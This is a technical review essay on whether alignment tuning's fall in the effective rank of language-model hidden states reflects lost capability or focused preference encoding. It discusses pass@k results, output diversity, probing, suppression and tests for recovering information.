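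They then looked for a cause inside the network by tracking the average size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive MLP units, and attention heads that spread their attention too widely or too narrowly. None of these indicators matched the loss of plasticity in every model. In the 106-million-parameter model, for instance, the weights shrank for a dozen cycles after learning had begun to slow. The indicators didn't include effective rank, so the study doesn't rule it out as a cause. The results do show that a plausible indicator can easily fit one model and fail on another.

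Alignment tuning is also much shorter than the training in these experiments, which is another reason not to apply their results to it. The 83-million-parameter model began to lose plasticity only after seven cycles, or 280 billion tokens. From the trend across model sizes, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters would need about 9 trillion. One pass through the 939,344 SFT prompts of Tülu 3 is less than 1 billion tokens, even at 1,000 tokens each. Alignment tuning might damage later learning in some other way, but it is far too short to do so through length of training alone.

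Liu and colleagues came closest to a direct test with their future-task scores, but other measures changed along with rank, so those results don't isolate its effect.

### More attempts, fewer solved problems

The most persuasive evidence of lost capability comes from what models write. Researchers often let a model attempt each problem many times and count the problems with at least one correct answer. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is

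$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Li and colleagues applied this test to Tülu 3.1 on AMC-23, a set of 40 problems from American mathematics competitions. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model beat its starting checkpoint when both had 16 attempts per problem, but the starting checkpoint did better when both had 256. Effective rank fell in the same stage. This is limited evidence that the narrower hidden states no longer support some solutions, because each problem accounts for 2.5 percentage points of the score.

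The reversal can occur without any solution disappearing. Suppose a test has two problems, and before tuning the model solves the first in 5 per cent of attempts and the second in 1 per cent. Tuning raises the first rate to 50 per cent and cuts the second to 0.1 per cent.

| Attempts per problem | Average solved before | Average solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 25% |
| 16 | 35% | 51% |
| 256 | 96% | 61% |
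| 2,048 | 100% | 94% |

The tuned model does better than the base model with 16 attempts and much worse with 256, but it can still solve both problems. It solves the second a tenth as often as the base model does, and most of the gap closes with 2,048 attempts.

The way researchers sample answers can make a rare solution disappear. Many tests use top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a limit such as 90 per cent and discards the rest. If two ways to begin a solution have probabilities of 85 and 15 per cent, both can be sampled. If the model becomes more confident and the probabilities shift to 92 and 8 per cent, the second can never be sampled, however many attempts are made. Multiplying the scores of all tokens by about 1.4 is enough to cause this shift, with no change to the hidden states.

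When k is high, a model can also succeed by luck. A model that guesses the right number once in 100 tries, with no valid reasoning, will "solve" the problem within 256 attempts 92 per cent of the time. Part of a drop in the score at 256 attempts could therefore come from the tuned model guessing less.

### Solutions that a model no longer starts

In 2025 Yue and colleagues used results of this kind to argue that RLVR does not enable a model to solve problems that its base model cannot. Researchers have since disagreed about how to interpret the fall in performance, relative to the base model, when both are given many attempts.

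*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that models can lose real capability under GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and rewards those that do better than the rest of the group. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92 per cent of the time. All eight answers then get the same reward, so the problem contributes almost nothing to training. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the shared weights, which may make the rare solution even rarer before GRPO ever rewards it.

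Zhou predicts that the damage will concentrate on problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2 to 10 per cent of attempts. In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the model did stop solving some problems of this kind after ordinary GRPO training. A modified version of GRPO keeps the model close to its base on problems where eight attempts by the base all failed. With this version, the model retained more of the rarely solved problems and also improved its accuracy on a single attempt. The accompanying mathematical model adds less support, because it assumes that training commits the language model entirely to a right or a wrong type of answer, and the loss follows directly from that assumption.

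*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026; a different Zhou) examines where in an answer a model loses solutions. The researchers used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. For the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and the target 24, a solution can start with "4 ×" or "5 −", among other options. A program can list every solution, so the researchers could see which ones a model had stopped finding. They tracked two 3-billion-parameter models through training, one with PPO and one with GRPO.

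| Checkpoint | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, before training | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Between steps 50 and 275, the PPO model became far more accurate on a single attempt but found only a third as many distinct solutions. Zhou and Li took 28 openings, each the first number and operator of a solution, that the model had used at step 50 but never chose in 320 attempts at step 275. They gave these openings to both versions of the model and let them continue. The later version completed a valid solution 53 per cent of the time and the earlier one 48 per cent, a difference well within the margin of error, so the model could still finish these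 solutions as well as before.

The hardest cases for this reading are 33 problems that the model solved at step 50 but not at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts. Inserting a workable opening into its failed attempts led to a valid solution about 18 per cent of the time. The hint gives away part of a short puzzle, but Zhou and Li put the comparable rate for trying the possible continuations at about 4 per cent. So the model had kept some relevant skill even on these problems.

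The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they use "lost" differently. For someone who runs the model without hints, a solution that doesn't appear in 2,048 attempts is lost for all practical purposes. The argument from rank requires the stronger claim that the hidden states no longer contain the information. If that were true, a hint of one number and one operator should not restore performance to its old level.

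The baseline matters too. The final PPO model solved more puzzles in 256 attempts than its true starting checkpoint did, and it found slightly more of the possible solutions. Its scores were lower only than at its own peak, at step 50. The starting checkpoint rarely wrote an answer in the required format, so its scores understate what it could do, but the comparison hardly shows that tuning reduced the model's capability.

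The length of training makes a large difference. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. On two difficult benchmarks, the last 15 passes raised the average score on one attempt from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while the score on 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6. The model also began to solve some problems on which the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed on a larger number that the base model had solved. A few of those gains and losses will be luck, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 23 per cent chance of solving it within 256.

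When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems that the current model had failed in all eight attempts, performance at 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. With no correct answers to reward, the updates only made the sampled wrong answers less likely. That seems unlikely to teach the model a missing solution, so the gain probably comes from spreading probability over answers it could already produce.

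The usual trade-off didn't appear in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Zhou and Li found that its score with 64 attempts, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, rose from 78.1 per cent after SFT to 78.4 after DPO and 82.8 after RLVR. They didn't report results with 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, where a fall would be more likely to show. Still, RLVR evidently doesn't have to shrink the set of problems a model can solve.

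### Less variety in the answers

People also complain that tuned models sound alike on questions that, unlike mathematics problems, have no right answer. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an earlier study, distinguished variety in next-token predictions from variety in whole answers and found that SFT and reward-based tuning affected the two differently.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety at each stage of post-training in Olmo 3. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they collected 16 answers, converted them into vectors with a separate embedding model and calculated how far apart the vectors were. The Think version reasons at length before answering, the Instruct version answers directly, and RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage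 of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Some of this variety was worth losing, because a model that makes many different mistakes gives varied answers, and correcting the mistakes makes the answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement on correct answers only. On three sets of mathematics problems, 57 to 64 per cent of the fall in variety remained, so most of it was a narrowing among correct answers. Less than 10 per cent remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and 83 per cent remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

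The narrowing didn't stop the models from solving school mathematics. On GSM8K, every version solved 94 to 97 per cent of problems within 16 attempts. The base model got 56 per cent right on a single attempt and Think got 93 per cent, so tuning had mainly made success more reliable. On HumanEval, less variety did hurt results over repeated attempts. Think beat Instruct on one attempt, by 87.7 to 81.2 per cent, but Instruct was ahead after 16, by 98.2 to 95.7. For creative writing, whether the trade-off is worthwhile is a matter of taste. A judge model chose the tuned models' stories over the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, even though 16 stories from a tuned model contained the equivalent of only 2.6 distinct ones, compared with 6.9 for the base model.

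That last figure is a Vendi score, which uses the same formula as the effective rank of hidden states and is easily confused with it. But its eigenvalues describe how similar the 16 answers to one prompt are, not how the model's activations vary across prompts.

Variety and effective rank don't seem to move together. SFT removed most of the variety from the Think version of Olmo 3, yet in Tülu 3.1 effective rank rose during SFT. Reinforcement learning hardly changed the variety of Think and Instruct, but it was the only stage that lowered Tülu's effective rank. The Instruct version, which started from Think's SFT checkpoint, also recovered a median of 40 per cent of the variety Think had lost after a further round of SFT on data from more sources. Because Tülu and Olmo 3 are different models, the mismatch between variety and rank could still be a coincidence. Measuring effective rank at each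 of Olmo 3's released checkpoints, on the prompts Karouzos and colleagues used, would show whether it is.

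## The argument that collapse means focused preference encoding

A fall in effective rank could also mean that tuning worked. Suppose tuning stretches the hidden states along a few directions that encode what people prefer and leaves the other directions unchanged. Effective rank would then fall even though the model has lost nothing, as in the earlier example of an amplified direction.

This argument holds only if tuning changes the hidden states along just a few directions, those directions encode the trained preference, and the other information in the hidden states remains.

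### Is the change confined to a few directions?

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, states the first premise, calling preference tuning "a directional, low rank process". Chaudhury ran 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B. Replacing the base model's hidden states at one layer with the tuned model's made the preferred answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. A version of the tuned states built from only four directions had nearly the same effect as the full states (161.6 against 160.3 in log-probability).

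The evidence is thin. Chaudhury puts the four directions' share of the variance at about 15 per cent in the text and at 98.6 per cent in a table. If the table is right, a few extreme activations could supply most of that variance, because the calculation uses every token and doesn't centre the states. A bigger problem is that the four directions come from the tuned model's hidden states as a whole, so we can't infer from them how many directions the difference between the two models occupies.

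Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, analysed that difference in three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each of 200 harmful requests, Nakamura subtracted the base model's hidden state at the last token from the tuned model's. The rank ratio of these 200 shifts is

$$\rho = \frac{k_{95}}{d},$$

where $k_{95}$ is the smallest number of directions that hold 95 per cent of the shifts' total squared length. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 12 directions give a ratio of about 0.003.

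Nakamura measured the shifts first with the chat template for the tuned model only and then, to remove the effect of the format, with the template for both models. A further version uses difference-in-differences, a method common in economics that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. The comparison group here is a set of 200 harmless factual questions. If $\Delta(x)$ is the template-matched shift for prompt x, the corrected shift for each harmful request is

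$$\Delta(x) - \text{average of } \Delta \text{ over the harmless questions}.$$

The table gives the rank ratios, averaged over layers. For comparison, Nakamura applied the template-matched measure to two ordinary contrasts in Llama and Gemma.

| Shifts | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, formats unmatched | 0.0113 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| Harmful requests, formats matched | 0.0029 | 0.0048 | 0.0044 |
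| Harmful requests, difference-in-differences | 0.0101 | 0.0119 | 0.0166 |
| Harmless questions, formats matched | 0.0059 | 0.0096 | 0.0050 |
| English versus French, formats matched | 0.0078–0.0081 | 0.0086–0.0104 | – |
| Questions versus statements, formats matched | 0.0086 | 0.0090 | – |

Matching the formats cuts the ratio by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9, so much of the apparent complexity of the change came from the template. The corrected values for harmful requests are very low, at 0.003 to 0.005, but those for ordinary concepts are only about two to three times higher, at 0.008 to 0.010. Nakamura concludes that a low ratio is a general property of concepts that a model represents linearly, not one specific to safety. The low ratio fits earlier findings that refusal behaviour depends on few directions, but this dependence could not have been inferred from the ratio alone.

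The ratio also looks small partly because it divides by the number of hidden units. With 200 prompts there can be at most 200 directions, so the ratio for Llama can't exceed about 0.05, however scattered the shifts are. Nakamura built a change along a single direction into a small test network with 128 hidden units and measured a ratio of 0.008, which is 1/128. The same change in Llama would give 0.0002. Comparing the numbers of directions is therefore safer, and it also shows where the concentration comes from.

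| Directions holding 95% of the shift on harmful requests | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formats matched | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| Minus the average shift on harmless questions | about 41 | about 43 | about 59 |
| Minus the average shift on harmful requests | 78 | 76 | 80 |

Each subtraction removes more of a shift that all the prompts share, so the count rises. For example, suppose tuning moves each of 200 prompts by 10 units along one common direction and by 1 unit along a direction of its own. The common direction holds 99 per cent of the total squared length, which is above the 95 per cent threshold, so the count is 1. Once the common shift is subtracted, only the 200 small movements remain, and it takes 190 directions to reach 95 per cent.

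In the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, the shared direction alone holds at least 80 per cent of the change's squared length. This undermines the inference from a concentrated change to a lower effective rank, because centring removes any shift that all the hidden states share. The most concentrated part of the change therefore can't be what lowers effective rank. Near rank-one accounts of DPO have the same problem. Only the part that varies from prompt to prompt can lower effective rank, and that part needs nearly 80 directions, compared with about 185 for random shifts of equal length. It is somewhat concentrated, but not in just a few directions.

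### Does tuning make preferences easier to read?

If tuning encodes a preference in the hidden states, a linear probe should detect it more easily afterwards. Sinha and colleagues tested this in their comparison of six preference-tuning methods. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each answer, subtracted the rejected answer's state from the preferred one's, and trained a probe to distinguish this difference from its negative. The table gives the probe's percentage accuracy at its best layer, where chance is 50%.

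| Method | SmolLM3 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 76.6 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| KTO | 92.2 | 95.8 | 97.0 |
| GRPO | 81.8 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 84.7 | 89.0 |
| SimPO (a version of DPO with no reference model) | 76.6 | 84.6 | 89.1 |
| DPO | 76.7 | 80.3 | 84.7 |
| ORPO | 76.9 | 78.6 | 85.4 |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read in every model. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen and had almost no effect in SmolLM3. So the second premise holds, at most, for some combinations of method and model.

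Even the gains are uncertain. The "before" row describes models that were already instruction-tuned, not pretrained ones. Sinha and colleagues also varied the version of the dataset by method, for both tuning and probing. KTO's version labels single answers instead of pairs, which could make its probing task easier. The best comparison is between PPO and GRPO, which shared a version. Their accuracies in Llama differ by ten points, so the dataset version alone doesn't explain GRPO's gain.

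Models whose preferences became easier to read didn't behave better either. After KTO, the average score on a conversation benchmark was slightly lower in all three models. After DPO, it was slightly higher in Llama and Qwen, the two models in which preferences had become harder to read. None of these differences exceeds 0.14 points out of 10, so they may be noise, but they don't suggest that a preference must be easy for a probe to find before it can affect the model's behaviour.

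Sinha and colleagues make one claim that directly supports the focus reading, which is that KTO concentrates preference signals in fewer, stronger directions. They infer this from sparse autoencoders they trained, small networks that rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Every combination used 64 entries, so a higher total activation means stronger entries, not more of them. In Llama, the total was 40 before tuning and 159 after KTO. But the first value comes from layer 11 and the second from layer 24, and hidden states usually have larger magnitudes in later layers. In Qwen, where both values come from layer 24, the total rose only from 573 to 600.

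Tuning makes even less difference when the starting point is a pretrained model. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained probes on three standard preference datasets, using models before any tuning and after preference tuning.

| Probe accuracy, before → after | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
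| HH-RLHF | 58.2 → 57.7 | 61.5 → 61.0 | 57.7 → 59.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 62.6 → 62.8 | 60.2 → 62.3 | 62.1 → 60.0 |
| Nectar | 77.7 → 79.4 | 79.0 → 80.4 | 75.3 → 76.3 |

Accuracy rose in six cases and fell in three. The largest changes were about 2 points, and the average was a gain of 0.6 points. The uncertainty on each figure is between 1.5 and 4 points. There was little room to improve on HH-RLHF, since human annotators agree with each other only about 63 per cent of the time. There was more room on Nectar, but the gains there were also below 2 points.

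Most of the signal a probe can read was therefore in the models before tuning. Memorised labels don't explain it, because Galatolo and Beloucif got 78 per cent on Nectar with Llama 2, which came out four months before that dataset. Some of the signal could still be superficial, because preferred and rejected answers in Nectar differ in length, and a probe might partly pick up length instead of quality.

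They also found that the distance between the average preferred state and the average rejected state grew by up to 40 per cent after tuning. If the spread within each group grew by the same proportion, the groups would overlap as much as before, and the probe would separate them no better. Such a stretch along an existing direction could lower effective rank, as the focus reading requires, without encoding anything new.

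The probes in Sinha and colleagues' study gained far more after KTO and GRPO. One likely reason is that the test answers came from the tuning datasets, so part of the gain could reflect memorization of those answers.

### Does the rest survive?

Tuned models tend to answer political questions even-handedly. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) investigated whether tuning achieves this by removing the model's representation of partisanship. Tam used a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress to find a partisan direction in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Scores along this direction correctly rank a Republican tweet against a Democratic one 93.5 per cent of the time.

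Tam then ran 84 unfinished sentences through the base and tuned models and scored the hidden states along that direction. Most of the sentences were about politics, history or science, and a few were about everyday matters such as cooking a steak.

| Partisan score | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

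The prompt "The Heritage Foundation promotes..." has the highest base score. The base model completed it in the conservative think tank's own voice, while the tuned model described the organisation and listed its positions. The standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07, a 91 per cent drop in variance along this direction. Yet the tuned model's hidden states still separate the two parties' tweets, so they still contain information about party.

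This is good evidence for the third premise. A direction can lose nearly all its variance on ordinary prompts and still carry the same distinction as before. The focus reading depends on this being true of the directions that tuning weakens.

The finding that the two models differ is less secure than the finding that the tuned model separates the parties. Tam trained the probe only on the tuned model and warns that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship. Tam also reports no other directions, so we can't tell whether the compression is specific to politics. If the tuned model received its prompts in a chat template, the format may also have made its hidden states more alike.

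Another of Tam's results suggests that the narrowing is broader. A sparse autoencoder with 32,768 dictionary entries, again limited to 64 per hidden state, used 706 different entries for the base model's responses to the prompts and only 244 for the tuned model's. Five entries that Tam had linked to political positions were sometimes active in the base model and never in the tuned one. Tam stresses that their values were exactly zero, but this type of autoencoder sets every entry outside the strongest 64 to zero, so an entry that had only weakened to 65th place would also have a value of zero.

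Some preferences may not survive alignment at all. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people in many countries. In pretrained models, preferred and rejected answers had clearly different average hidden states. In the developers' tuned versions, the difference was much smaller or absent. Galatolo and Beloucif say that alignment "erased" it, but this claim is stronger than the evidence, since two averages can move close together while a faint difference remains. Still, preferences outside the mainstream evidently become less prominent, and the third premise may fail for people whose preferences the tuning data underrepresent.

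### Suppression instead of new encoding

Tam's result also counts against the second premise. Focused encoding means that a direction for the trained preference grows. Tam found that an existing direction shrank, and found no new direction for neutrality. The simplest interpretation is that tuning taught the model to rely less on partisan distinctions it already represented.

To test this, Tam added the dictionary directions for partisan positions to both models' hidden states as they wrote. The base model's text became partisan, but the tuned model's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that tuning disconnects partisan representations from the output without deleting them. "Disconnects" is a little too strong, because Tam's earlier work made the same tuned model produce partisan text by pushing along the whole partisan direction.

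Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, found a similar pattern among a network's components. They switched off one attention head or MLP at a time and measured how much this strengthened or weakened a chosen preference. On the same prompt, some components supported the preferred behaviour and others opposed it. DPO changed these effects substantially, and it could weaken the opposing components without removing them. For example, if the effects added up, which the researchers caution they need not, support of 3 and opposition of 2.5 would leave net support of 0.5. Reducing the opposition to 1 would raise net support to 2 without any change in the supporting components.

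Zhang, Guo and colleagues also provide some support for the focused-encoding view. They froze the model's weights and trained small add-ons that adjust the hidden states at a few places. Add-ons with between 256 and 16,384 parameters came close to DPO's results on three tasks, including summarising online posts. A small change can therefore be enough to make a model express a preference. This doesn't show that DPO itself makes a small change, and the experiment didn't measure effective rank.

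Focus and suppression have different effects on the spectrum. Take the earlier example of 100 directions with equal variance, whose participation ratio is 100.

| Change | Participation ratio |
|---|---|
| Triple the spread along one direction (focus) | 65 |
| Cut the spread along one direction by 70% (suppression, as in Tam's data) | 99 |
| Cut the spread along 42 directions by 70% | 65 |

Strengthening one preference can lower the ratio by a third, but suppressing one topic barely changes it. Suppression would have to reach 42 of the 100 directions to lower it as much, and the result would then be hard to call focused. If the suppressed direction had been dominant, the ratio would rise. So even if Tam is right about partisanship, compressing that one direction wouldn't explain a fall of 20 per cent or more in a model's effective rank.

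### What a focused-encoding claim must show

In the first row of that table, removing the stretched direction leaves both versions of the model with a participation ratio of 99. Anyone claiming focus in a real model first has to show, in the same way, that the fall in rank disappears when the preference direction is removed. Removing whichever direction is strongest would not be enough, because that direction might encode the chat format or belong to an extreme activation.

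The direction also has to represent a preference, not just something correlated with it. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) give an example of good evidence for this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B many pairs of tasks, let each model choose which task to carry out, and used the choices to estimate how much it favoured each task. They then trained a linear probe to predict these estimates from the hidden states.

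On tasks from topics left out of training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the measured values in Gemma and 0.87 in Qwen. A probe trained on the output of a separate text-embedding model did worse, so the content of the tasks didn't account for all of the result. When a prompt included a line such as "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese also changed with the models' choices, with a correlation of about 0.95.

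A direction that predicts choices might not influence them. Gilg and colleagues tested this in Gemma by adding the direction to the hidden states of the first task's description and subtracting it from those of the second. This raised the probability of choosing the first task to about 99 per cent, while reversing the direction lowered it to about 1 per cent. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The probe direction's effect was strongest at layer 23, although the probe predicted best at layer 32, so the layer where a preference is easiest to read may not be the one where it most affects choices. In Qwen the same intervention had no comparable effect, even though the probe was more accurate, so high probe accuracy doesn't show that a direction influences choices.

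A direction that passes both tests may not be the only one that encodes the preference. Gilg and colleagues found several probes at right angles to one another that all tracked preferences, and they claim only that a preference direction exists. A linear probe yields a single direction, however many carry the information. To show that tuning focused the encoding, researchers would need to count how many independent directions predict the preference before and after tuning, and find that the number fell or that one came to dominate.

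The comparison with the starting checkpoint is essential because the signal may predate tuning, as it did in Galatolo and Beloucif's pretrained models. Gilg and colleagues studied how tuned models represent preferences but did not test whether tuning created the representation. A direction that grows during tuning should also grow much less in a control run with swapped preference labels.

Lastly, the claim needs evidence that the model can still use unrelated information. A probe alone can't provide it, as Tam's partisan direction shows. A probe can tell the two parties apart almost perfectly from the tuned model's hidden states, but the model's text hardly reflects the difference.

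## Tests that separate lost information from rescaled information

Researchers can't tell from effective rank whether tuning removed the information that the weakened directions encoded or only changed its strength. They need tests that compare the model before and after tuning, text by text, or that intervene in the tuned model.

### Mapping the tuned states back

The most direct test is to reconstruct the old hidden states from the new ones. A researcher runs the same texts through both checkpoints, centres both sets of states and uses some of the texts to find the matrix W that minimises

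$$\sum_{x}\lVert h(x) - W\tilde h(x)\rVert^2,$$

where h(x) is the starting checkpoint's state for text x and $\tilde h(x)$ is the tuned model's. The score for a direction u, on texts left out of the fit, is

$$R^2(u) = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \left(u\cdot(h(x)-W\tilde h(x))\right)^2}{\sum_x \left(u\cdot h(x)\right)^2}.$$

A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the map does no better than guessing the average.

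In the earlier example of 100 directions with equal variance, amplifying one direction tenfold leaves every score at 1, because W can divide that direction by ten. Deleting a direction lowers its score to 0, but the average over all 100 is still 0.99, so researchers have to report each direction's score separately.

Scoring each axis separately can still miss the deleted direction. When the variances are equal, the axes of the cloud are arbitrary, so the deleted direction could lie at the same angle to all of them. Each axis would then score 0.99, and none would stand out. It is safer to use the reconstruction errors on one set of texts to find the worst-recovered direction, then score that direction on another set.

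The fit also needs a lot of data. For normally distributed states with 4,096 dimensions, a direction with a true score of 0.80 would get about 0.66 with W fitted on 10,000 texts, and 0.78 with 50,000. Penalizing large entries of W is the usual remedy for scarce data, but it is risky here because undoing strong shrinkage requires large entries.

*Task Matrices* (2025) assumes a linear map in the opposite direction, from a base model's states to a fine-tuned model's. That map can fit well even if tuning has lost information, because deleting a direction is itself a linear map. A poor fit from the fine-tuned states back to the base states isn't conclusive either, since tuning may have re-encoded the information nonlinearly. Replacing W with a small neural network would help to check for that.

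### Probes with added noise

A recovery map or an ordinary linear probe can succeed on a direction too faint for the model to use. Adding random noise to the states before training and testing the probe distinguishes these faint directions from stronger ones.

Suppose French and English prompts sit at +1 and −1 along some direction. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, a probe is right 97.7 per cent of the time. If tuning shrinks the gap tenfold, accuracy drops to 57.9 per cent, although it would still be 100 per cent without noise. If tuning deletes the direction, accuracy is 50 per cent at every noise level. The noise level at which accuracy falls to 75 per cent is a useful summary, because it shrinks by the same factor as the gap, from 1.48 to 0.148.

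The size of the noise should be a fixed fraction of the typical state's length after layer normalisation, because later layers receive the state in that form. Otherwise a model whose states had only grown longer would look more robust.

### Restoring the old variances

If tuning has only rescaled the hidden states, undoing the rescaling might bring back behaviour that disappeared. For each axis $u_i$ of the starting checkpoint's cloud, let $s_i$ and $\tilde s_i$ be the standard deviations along it before and after tuning, and let m be the tuned model's average state. The researcher replaces each tuned state with

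$$m + \sum_i \frac{s_i}{\tilde s_i}\,\big(u_i\cdot(\tilde h - m)\big)\,u_i,$$

with $\tilde h$ uncentred here, and lets the remaining layers run. A deleted direction has nothing left to amplify. A failure is harder to interpret, because the later layers may have adapted to the new scales.

The closest experiment so far removes a shift instead of restoring variances. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small transformer facts about two groups of fictitious people, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came from the same pool as the second group's. Recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly returned even though those facts never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly.

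Training on the new facts had shifted all the hidden states in one shared direction, towards the new answers. When the researchers subtracted the average change from the old facts' output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on invented people and removed the strongest direction from each weight update. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit also hurt recall of the new facts. However, once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited one at the same accuracy on new ones, so the edit did more than undo the training.

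Effective rank could miss this kind of forgetting altogether. Adding a shared vector of length 30 to states that vary in 100 directions, with a variance of 1 in each, increases their typical length from 10 to about 32. Normalisation then scales the states back to length 10, which reduces the standard deviation in each direction to roughly a third of its former value. Each direction still has the same share of the total variance, so the centred participation ratio is still about 100.

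Variance is also an unreliable guide to which directions to restore. Nakamura deleted directions of the tuning shift, one at a time, from the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model refused 97 per cent of harmful requests with no deletion, 84 per cent without the strongest direction, and 99 per cent without the second strongest.

### How fast a lost skill comes back

A model that has kept the information behind a skill should need little training to recover the skill. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) calls forgetting reversible if brief retraining restores performance almost to its original level.

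Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, observed both suppression and loss in a single training run. They trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol has six interchangeable expansions, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other three. But for orders of magnitude more steps, their hidden states remained nearly the same whether a text contained an omitted expansion or a permitted one, and the models could still use the omitted ones as context for predictions. The representations decayed only after that.

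The time to suppression was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time to information loss was proportional to 1/η². We would expect this if consistent gradients cause the suppression and accumulated random noise in the weights causes the loss. A learning rate ten times smaller would delay suppression tenfold and information loss a hundredfold. Alignment tuning usually has a much lower learning rate than pretraining, so it may well stop after suppression but before information loss, though nobody has shown this for a large model.

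Luo and colleagues also trained a transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing in French long before step 100, but its representations of French began to degrade at about step 100. If French returned to the training data before that step, the model recovered it immediately, but relearning was much less successful later. Experiments on two small Qwen coding models gave similar results only in some cases.

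Relearning speed should be compared with a baseline, because a capable model may learn any skill quickly. The best baseline is a model that behaves the same but never had the skill. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) describes this design in its review of earlier work. The test should also check the model's other abilities. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of unlearning methods, models treated with two methods recovered sooner than successfully retrained ones after seeing five forgotten examples. Models treated with another method also recovered within four or five passes, but their accuracy on the data they were supposed to retain was zero.

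Slow relearning isn't proof of loss, because an amplified direction can also slow down learning along faint directions that are still intact.

### What each reading predicts

The argument from lost capability predicts the results in the second column, and the argument from focused preferences predicts those in the third.

| Test | If tuning deleted information | If tuning only rescaled it | Status |
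|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery map | Score near 0 in some directions | Score near 1 in every direction | Proposal |
| Probe with noise | Chance accuracy at every noise level | Accurate without noise; weakened directions fail at lower noise | Proposal; researchers have run ordinary probes |
| Restored variances | Lost behaviour stays lost | Lost behaviour returns, if later layers can still use it | Proposal; Palit and colleagues removed a shared shift |
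| Relearning | As slow as in a model that never had the skill | Usually faster | Luo and colleagues ran it after narrow SFT, without measuring rank |

A real model could produce a mixed result, in which a direction passes the recovery-map test but fails the probe at low noise. The information would then exist but be too weak to be of much use. This would support a weaker version of the capability argument, in which the model needs retraining or rescaling but not new knowledge.

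### Feature dictionaries for base and chat models

In a related comparison, *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on six base models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and applied them to the chat versions. The share of variance that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct rose by 7 to 8 percentage points. Switching the base models' input from web text to conversations accounted for about 5 of those points, so tuning accounted for only 2 or 3.

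The chat models often used different features for the same text. Galichin and colleagues selected the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens whose hidden states differed most between the two models. Each state had 100 active features, and the overlaps they report correspond to 18 to 67 shared features. They call this difference feature drift and argue that tuning mostly changes when existing features become active.

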